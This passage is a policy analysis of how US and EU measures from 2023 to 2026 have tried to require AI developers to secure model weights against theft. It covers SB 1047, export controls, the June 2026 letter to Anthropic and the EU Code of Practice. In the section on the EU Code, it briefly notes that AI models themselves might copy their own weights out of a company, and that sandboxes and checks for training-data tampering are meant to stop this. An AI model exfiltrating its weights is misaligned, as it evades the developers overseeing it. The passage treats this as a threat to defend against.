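President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 placed a binding duty on AI developers only to report to the government. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industries important to national defence. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

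Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them physically and digitally. They also had to describe how they protected the training process "against sophisticated threats". That phrase came close to naming an attacker, but a company could comply by reporting that its protection was poor. The reports could have shown officials how secure each developer was and helped them write a standard, but the reporting section gave officials no power to demand improvements.

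In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau could already survey the defence industry, but according to Mondaq, companies had to report only when it sent out a survey. The rule would have required reports every quarter without one. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers would first have notified the bureau of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those planned for the next six months, and then answered its questions.

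The Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed the information to ensure that these technologies "can withstand cyberattacks". The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients of civil and criminal penalties for not complying, so a company could have been punished for failing to report, but not for weak security.

The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A further order that month, reproduced by CustomsMobile, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. According to the law firm Steptoe, the proposed rule relied principally on the order and the Defense Production Act. The Act was still in force, so a later president could have restored the reports without a new statute. However, a president can cancel a duty that a predecessor created by order. Trump could not have abolished the nuclear licence by order,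 because a statute requires it.

### SB 1047 and sophisticated attackers

California's legislature came much closer to an attacker-class requirement. In August 2024 it passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some costly modified versions of them.

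Before training began, the developer had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker that gets into an organisation's systems and stays there. The bill's definition of the term covered hacking, physical methods and deception.

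In RAND's terms, the clause clearly covered the state operations in OC4 and OC5, and probably the strongest criminal gangs in OC3. It did not distinguish between these classes, so a court would have had to decide how much defence was reasonable against each. The duty was weaker than a nuclear operator's because a developer had to consider foreign intelligence services but did not have to be able to defeat them, and a successful theft would not by itself have proved a violation.

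*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the clause for going too far and called it the bill's "single biggest flaw". The post quotes the clause without the word "reasonable", which is in the version the legislature passed. Adding that word made the duty achievable but vaguer. Without it, a court could more easily have treated any break-in by a state as a violation, even one that no available defence could have stopped.

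The bill left the technical details to industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the federal AI Safety Institute, which developers would have had to consider. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety and security plan with those of companies with similar models, although the comparison would not have been conclusive. This would have helped the state's attorney general act against a company that lagged behind the others. But if all the leading developers had been at SL3, the comparison would not have made any of them look unreasonable.

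California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the attorney general the full report on request. Earlier amendments would have started the audits in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a theft of model weights that increased the risk of catastrophic harm.

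The attorney general could have asked a court to order better security. To obtain a fine, the attorney general would have had to show that the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Stolen weights might well have counted as stolen property, but a developer with weak defences that nobody had yet exploited would often have escaped a fine.

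SB 1047 included a duty, a rough standard, an inspector and a sanction, but it did not require a licence, so a developer could judge its own protection adequate and start training without official approval.

### The reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said the state had a role in addressing national security risks.

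In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the duty to protect weights, the audits or the reference to sophisticated attackers. His warning of a "false sense of security" referred to confidence that the state had AI under control.

Newsom's objections are also weaker when applied to theft. Whether the developer's customers use a model for high-risk or everyday tasks makes no difference to someone copying its weights. Training cost is a fair guide to which weights most need guarding, because a thief saves most by stealing the most expensive model. A cheap model may be dangerous, as Newsom argued, but a well-funded attacker could probably train a similar one instead of stealing it.

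Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those he stated. The industry's opposition was prominent enough to make the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Newsom noted in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But nothing in the message suggests that he vetoed the bill because of its security clause.

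### Security standards and permission to deploy in S.5616

In 2024, five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which combined security standards with control over releases. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an official with national security experience. The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and several other agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it recruit experts.

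The bill would have required CISA to develop or identify security standards for model weights "and other sensitive information", a phrase broad enough to include algorithmic insights. CISA would have coordinated with the NSA, the standards agency NIST and the new office. Developers would have had to implement the standards and report on their progress, and the office could have set up ways to verify that progress. The bill did not name an attacker, but the NSA's involvement could have brought knowledge of foreign intelligence services into the standards. The bill set no deadline for the security standards, but it gave the office a year to issue its standards for testing models.

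Under a separate procedure for releases, a developer would have had to test its model with the office's evaluation, submit the results and give notice that it wanted to deploy. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and banned the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. This was more like a veto than a licence, because a developer would have needed no approval if the office did nothing.

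The bill only loosely connected permission to deploy with security. Reviewers had to check compliance with the whole Act, including the security standards, but the stated ground for a ban was the risk the model posed, so a developer could have argued that poor security alone did not justify a ban. Deployment meant giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could have trained a model and used it internally without a review. The bill covered only models accessible to users in the United States, so it was unclear whether the security standards applied to weights before release.

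A developer that refused to comply would have faced heavier sanctions than under California's bill. The office could have fined a company up to $1 million a day for breaking any requirement, including the security standards. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. But the senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

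### What later law kept

SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047, mostly requires disclosure. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights", the same term as in the 2023 commitments. The legislature dropped the general duty to provide reasonable protection. Amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis describes the possible thieves only as "internal or external parties", which covers everyone from an amateur to a state and doesn't indicate how strong the defence against any of them must be.

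## Export licences and access to chips as conditions for security, 2025 and 2026

Congress enacted none of the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024, but the federal government already licensed exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department decides which sensitive goods, software and technology may go abroad, to whom and on what terms. An export can include sending a file to another country or showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export".

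BIS can attach security conditions to an individual licence, or exempt a company from needing a licence for as long as it meets such conditions. For a firm that builds data centres outside the United States and needs Nvidia's chips, either arrangement works much like a reactor's operating licence. The firm must satisfy officials before it gets the chips and admit their inspectors afterwards, and it can lose its permission if it falls short. Losing permission would harm the firm less than it would harm a nuclear operator, however, because its data centres would normally keep running on the chips they already had.

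### Model weights in the diffusion rule of January 2025

BIS first used this power to protect model weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, argued that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance, but that the same models could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

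The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights) anywhere in the world. According to BIS (2025), officials would presume against granting a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained in a data centre with advanced American chips.

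The rule did not protect all weights. Developers remained free to publish theirs, and the threshold for control rose as published models improved, because the rule exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. This made sense for an export control, since a rival has little to gain from stealing something no better than what it can download. However, a developer near the threshold could have lost its security duty because another company published a model.

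Companies based in the United States or a partner country could take controlled weights abroad without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met the rule's security conditions and kept them out of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The rule also let these companies' permanent employees work with the weights whatever their nationality, so an American developer could keep its foreign researchers without applying for deemed-export licences.

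### Approved data-centre operators and their security conditions

The main incentive to accept the security conditions was access to chips. The rule limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further applications. Operators could avoid the limit by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had approved in advance. A company with national approval could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, more than six times the limit for a whole country without such approvals.

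Companies based in the United States or a partner country could instead apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres in any country except Macau and the embargoed ones. They could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The owner of the chips applied, but if another firm ran the data centre or managed its guards, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that BIS might want written assurances from that firm too.

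The cyber conditions started from FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services sold to the federal government, and added nine controls from the government's general catalogue. One of these has testers try to get past a building's entrance controls, a mild version of the nuclear industry's mock attacks. Operators also had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights.

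If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to limit that interface to a few defined functions, such as answering queries. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. Most ordinary connections are far faster, so in practice the condition would have put nearly every route to the weights behind a restricted interface.

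The physical conditions included server rooms without windows and either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff before letting them in unescorted. They had to turn away anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an embargoed country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there. They also had to have an insider-threat programme and show that no embargoed country had influence over their ownership.

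The diffusion rule's conditions combined measures from RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks. Restricted interfaces belong to SL3 and FedRAMP High to SL4, but the rule did not require SL4's four independent layers of security. It also did not specify which attackers operators had to withstand. One item on its demanding list of measures required operators to assess the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", which left each company to decide whom to defend against.

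An outside assessor accredited by the FedRAMP programme had to attest every year that the operator met the catalogue controls. BIS could inspect records on site, and the operator had to report any requirement it failed to meet. The sanctions included losing approved status in one country or worldwide, being refused chips or licences, and any other penalties the law allowed. The rule therefore set an enforceable security standard, with penalties that mattered to the company, without a new act of Congress.

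BIS gave itself less room to tighten the standard than the NRC has. It could add requirements for a company seeking national approval, depending on the country, but it could not require anything beyond the published list for universal approval. The security conditions were also weakest in the United States. An approved operator could store controlled weights at a site that did not meet the conditions if the site was in a partner country, including the United States, but facilities elsewhere had to comply. A developer that trained and stored its model in an American data centre exported nothing, so the rule did not require it to protect the model.

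### Security terms for data centres on federal land

The day after BIS issued the diffusion rule, Biden signed an order that could have covered part of this domestic gap. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the defence and energy departments each to find at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres, which were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. As landlord, the government could make security requirements a condition of the lease.

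Companies that wanted a site had to submit a plan for "lab-security measures", including rules on who and what could enter, and the departments had to weigh these plans when choosing tenants. The leases would have required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which covered model weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site or that came from work performed there. Tenants would also have had to report their investors, exclude any the departments rejected on national security grounds, and let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate their models.

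The Commerce Department had to choose the standards in consultation with the defence and energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. This would have involved people who know how foreign intelligence services operate, while the FedRAMP assessors used under the diffusion rule might not have known this. But officials had to choose from "available standards and guidelines", and nobody had yet written one for SL5. The Institute was to develop security guidelines for frontier training, so the terms might have become stricter over time.

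The order applied to American developers, but only to those that wanted to build on federal land. A developer that found the terms too strict could build on private land instead. The departments could also leave out a term if they judged that it did not serve national defence, national security or the public interest.

### The withdrawal of both measures and the chip rules that followed

Neither the diffusion rule nor Executive Order 14141 lasted long enough to change how anyone guarded model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. Its main security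 conditions were not due to apply until January 2026, so no operator had to meet them. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

BIS promised a replacement for the diffusion rule but left the old text in the regulations for another 18 months. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) explained that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. No earlier rule had controlled the export of model weights.

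Security terms returned in a narrower form when the administration loosened its policy on selling chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and let officials decide case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions required exporters to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, have a third party in the United States test the goods, check who the customers were and guard against unauthorised remote use.

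Like the diffusion rule, these conditions require safeguards and an outside check in exchange for chips. However, they are meant to control who uses the chips. A Chinese buyer would not normally hold an American developer's closed weights, so the new terms did nothing to protect those weights.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law directly against an American developer, Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's newly released Mythos and Fable models.

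Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). His stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department also threatened criminal charges.

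Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The diffusion rule had exempted such employees. Under the letter, a foreign researcher in the United States needed a government licence to work on a model they might have helped build.

Anthropic disabled both models that night for every customer, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company did this to ensure compliance. The order was about foreigners, but everyone lost access because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign. No AI law or bill of the previous three years had affected a developer so quickly.

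Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials in Washington the following Monday, and the two sides held further talks about security by video. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to named organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages in which Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place and noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

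The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, following what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company. The quoted passages don't explain what the safeguards were. They might have included stronger protection for the weights, but could equally have been checks on customers, which would better fit the stated worry about who could use the models. The episode is therefore good evidence that the department can get a developer to negotiate, but much weaker evidence that it can make a developer improve its security against theft.

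### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first writing a general rule. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, members of Congress wrote that they understood the legal basis to be section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a section on military intelligence users. The government had not published Lutnick's letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) also notes, so the members had to rely on public accounts and experts.

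The claim that using a model is an export was the weak point. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had for years held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code or controlled technology. A customer who types questions into Fable receives answers but not the model's weights. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about whether the government can decide who may access AI systems.

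The department's legal case was probably stronger for employees than for customers. An engineer who can open the files that hold the weights receives the technology itself, just as a foreign engineer does by reading the plans for a jet engine. Customers normally have no such access. A narrower letter, limited to people who can reach the weights, would have been easier to defend in court and would have addressed theft more directly. Because the department withdrew the controls so soon, Anthropic had little reason to test either theory before a judge.

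The department's process was also open to criticism. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to. The diffusion rule, by contrast, followed what Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls "a broad interagency process". The Export Control Reform Act calls for BIS's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The letter was timely, but a developer reading about it could not have worked out what level of security would have kept it from receiving a similar letter.

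### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In November BIS returned to general rules and to regulating chips. American law had limited the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold remote computing power to Chinese companies.

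The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100 chips in total across linked data centres. Clusters for training frontier models are much larger. Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

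The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. BIS (2026) said in its press release that it aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule's licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so an operator that bought them for permitted customers needs new permission before renting too many of them to Chinese customers. A regulator could impose a security duty in the same way, by making an operator's permission depend on keeping its defences up to standard.

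The rule as written contains no such condition. It formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights, which was the only measure that had dealt with weights directly. That category had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

Congress has been working on the same gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The act would extend export controls to rented chips. In early December 2026 lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Better control over who can rent chips would still leave it to American developers to secure their own model weights.

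### What an export licence can require of a developer at home

Export law's great advantage is speed. Officials did not draft a bill or hold a hearing before Anthropic's models went offline, and they can still send such letters. Frontier developers also depend on foreign customers and researchers, so the threat of a licence requirement is serious for all of them. A fine of a few million dollars would probably matter less to them than having to take their most advanced models offline for two weeks.

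A company can satisfy an export control simply by keeping foreigners out. If a developer responded to a letter like Lutnick's by dismissing its foreign staff and serving only verified Americans, it would comply in full, but a hacker working for a foreign state could enter its network as easily as before. Removing foreign employees might close off a few routes for spies, but Americans can be insider threats too. The developer would also lose researchers it needed, perhaps including some who would have improved its security.

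Theft also fits awkwardly into this law because the regulations punish companies that send controlled technology abroad without permission. When a foreign service steals the weights, the service is the one sending them abroad, so the department would have to argue that poor defences made the developer responsible. Nothing in the diffusion rule or the quoted parts of the June letter clearly links poor defences to responsibility for the export.

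BIS could solve part of the problem by restoring a control on weights and exempting foreign staff only at companies that had shown they could withstand, for example, an OC3 attacker. The diffusion rule exempted these workers without conditions, though it did make some storage abroad conditional on security. Making the staff exemption conditional too would give nearly every frontier developer a strong reason to meet the standard across the network where its foreign staff work, which in practice would often mean the whole company. This would regulate domestic security indirectly, and developers could challenge it by arguing that export law does not allow that. A new administration could also cancel the condition as quickly as the diffusion rule was cancelled.

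Chips would offer a more direct route, since every developer needs them, but BIS has power over them only when someone sends them abroad. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence. To make security a condition of buying or running large numbers of chips at home, Congress would have to create a domestic permit, and it would face much the same arguments over standards and competition that stalled the licensing proposals of 2023.

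## The European Union's security commitments since July 2025

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the Union's market, wherever it keeps the weights, whereas American export law applies to a developer when its customers, staff or data centres are foreign. The Act therefore requires an American developer with European customers to protect weights stored in a data centre in Texas.

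That duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models are as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSET (2025) lists four duties for providers of such models: to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to ensure cyber and physical security. The security must be "adequate" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

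### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but does not specify which attackers a company must stop. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that adds some detail. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with the Act either way.

The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to meet their duties for models with systemic risk. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. However, the chapter itself, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It is safer for a company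 to plan on this more cautious reading, under which a signatory has a recognised way to make its case but the Commission could still find its security inadequate.

### The security goal and its attackers

A signatory first names the attackers it intends to withstand. It then chooses measures against them, checks that the measures work and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

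The Security Goal is a company's statement of which attackers its security must withstand. It must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of what the company's models can do now and will likely be able to do later. The Code's glossary defines a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to one by ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

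This description matches RAND's OC3 class almost exactly, but uses euros instead of dollars. The Code therefore contains an attacker-class requirement, although it describes the attacker in the glossary and the commitment does not mention OC3. The Code is the only AI measure described so far that has taken effect and defines an attacker by people, time and money.

The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers AI models, which might copy their own weights out of the company, and accidental leaks. The Code does not specify an insider's skills or budget. But because the definition includes senior managers, a company that took it literally would make sure that no single executive could remove the weights.

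The definition of the outside attacker could become outdated, because ten professionals with good AI tools can probably do more each year with the same €1 million. The chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### How the drafters removed RAND's levels

Earlier drafts referred to RAND's levels by name. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) asked for protection against well-resourced non-state actors and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". They had added the level in response to calls for more concrete measures in feedback on the first draft, and they expected comments on it.

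Respondents then objected that the security measures were too prescriptive. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) kept SL3 but changed how companies could meet it. Signatories had to achieve the SL3 goal "or equivalent", and measures such as background checks became examples of how to do so. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires neither SL3 nor SL4. It mentions RAND's report only in its reporting rules, as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures against.

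| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal or equivalent | None named |
| Minimum attacker | Well-resourced non-state actors; insiders | The same, with AI systems among the insiders | Non-state operation of a stated size; insiders, including AI |
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | SL4 or equivalent required if the company reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | Part of the Security Goal if the company expects them; no level |
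| Assets | Unreleased weights and related assets, such as algorithmic insights | Unreleased weights, insights, training data and code | Models and their infrastructure; detailed measures for unreleased weights |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as necessary; given as an example | Regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |

The drafts included notes explaining changes in wording, but the final chapter has none. The chairs' statement refers only generally to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The drafters may have been reluctant to tie a European rule to a scale that a private American institute could revise. Companies may also have resisted SL3 because, on public estimates, it was about the highest level the leading developers had reached.

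The removal matters most when judging whether a company complies. Unlike RAND's SL3, the Code does not specify, even roughly, how reliably the defence must work. The company must make the risk from theft "acceptable" under criteria it writes itself. If one company expects to stop a ten-person gang nine times in ten and another expects to stop the same gang six times in ten, both could report that they had met their goal.

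Naming the attacker is still useful because a signatory cannot later argue that it only meant to keep out amateurs. The definition also gives testers a team size, a budget and a time limit that a developer could not easily call unfair.

### State attackers

Foreign intelligence services fall under "other expected threat actors". The third draft would have required SL4 from a company that could reasonably foresee an OC4 operation, which is a standard operation by a leading state service. The final Code requires a company that expects such an attacker to include it in its Security Goal, but does not define the size of a state operation, so a developer could use "state actors" to mean a small government hacking team or the 1,000 people of OC5.

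A leading developer would struggle to argue that it expected no state attackers. Security reviewers have reportedly warned that OpenAI and Anthropic are highly vulnerable to them. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore object to a Security Goal that left states out. It would have weaker grounds to object if a company included states but assumed they would mount only a weak operation.

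The insider rules cover some attacks by states. They apply to people with access, so they would seem to cover a foreign agent who had obtained a job at the company, but not a remote attack by an intelligence service. The loss of the SL4 requirement matters most for these remote attacks.

The Code has no equivalent of the American rule that excuses nuclear operators from defending against enemies of the United States. But it does not define state attackers, so in practice each company decides how much to defend against them.

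### Measures for weights and insiders

To meet its Security Goal, a signatory has to adopt the measures in an appendix or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives. One objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the matching measure is a secure register of the devices and places that hold them. A signatory that uses a different method has to explain to the AI Office why it is equally effective. A signatory that adopts every listed measure must still meet its Security Goal, just as a nuclear plant must still defeat the design basis threat.

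Several measures protect unreleased weights directly:

- Devices that store weights must raise an alert if someone copies them to a device the company does not manage.
- The company encrypts stored and moving weights, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into memory that does not retain them.
- Only staff who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the company regularly inspects these for unauthorised people and devices.
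- The company approves each person and program with access to the weights, and checks the approvals at least every six months.
- It also reviews the software that can reach the weights, limits how fast data can leave through it, and limits how many people have less restricted access.

The appendix also includes confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, but only "as appropriate". Companies can phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable during development.

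To guard against human insiders, the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights. Staff must learn to recognise and report insider threats, and the company periodically tests their integrity. To guard against AI insiders, the Code requires sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop a model from reaching other systems. Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering.

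The Code's detailed rules protect weights much better than algorithmic insights. The third draft's security commitment expressly covered insights, training data and training code, but the final appendix's rules on registers, encryption and access apply only to model parameters (weights). General measures such as strong passwords and up-to-date software also protect research documents, but signatories do not have to limit who reads them. The Code has no equivalent of compartmentalisation, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle for protecting insights.

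The Code stops requiring protection for a model's weights once the company publishes or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The American diffusion rule had a similar exemption, with the same drawback. The European exemption is only from the Code, so Article 55 would still require adequate protection for any such model with systemic risk.

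### Outside reviews and reports

The requirement for outside review became weaker with each draft. The final Code calls for independent validation of a developer's security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer with a good security team could reasonably decide that its expertise was adequate and skip the review. The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the developer's systems, but the testers can be employees.

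The Code requires more outside scrutiny of dangerous capabilities than of security. A signatory must have qualified outsiders test its model for these capabilities unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory has looked for evaluators and found none. Security seems to need at least as much outside scrutiny, because a company can misjudge its defences as easily as its model.

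Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe the Security Goal, the measures and how they meet the goal, and include any available reports from outside security reviews. The signatory may redact passages only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for defences against states, because an American developer that relied on classified information might have to redact the part the AI Office most needed to see.

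A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET criticises as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. If someone steals the model's weights, the company must normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the theft. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

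In November 2026 civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the Union should build the capacity to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The security commitment fits that description because the company names the attackers it must withstand, decides what risk is acceptable and can judge for itself whether it needs an outside reviewer.

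### Signatories and companies outside the Code

Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI voiced support for the Code in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included all four supporters, as well as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on protecting weights.

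A company that has not signed the Code must show by other means that its security is adequate. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators want from such companies. Drawing on his work representing model providers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a company to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way".

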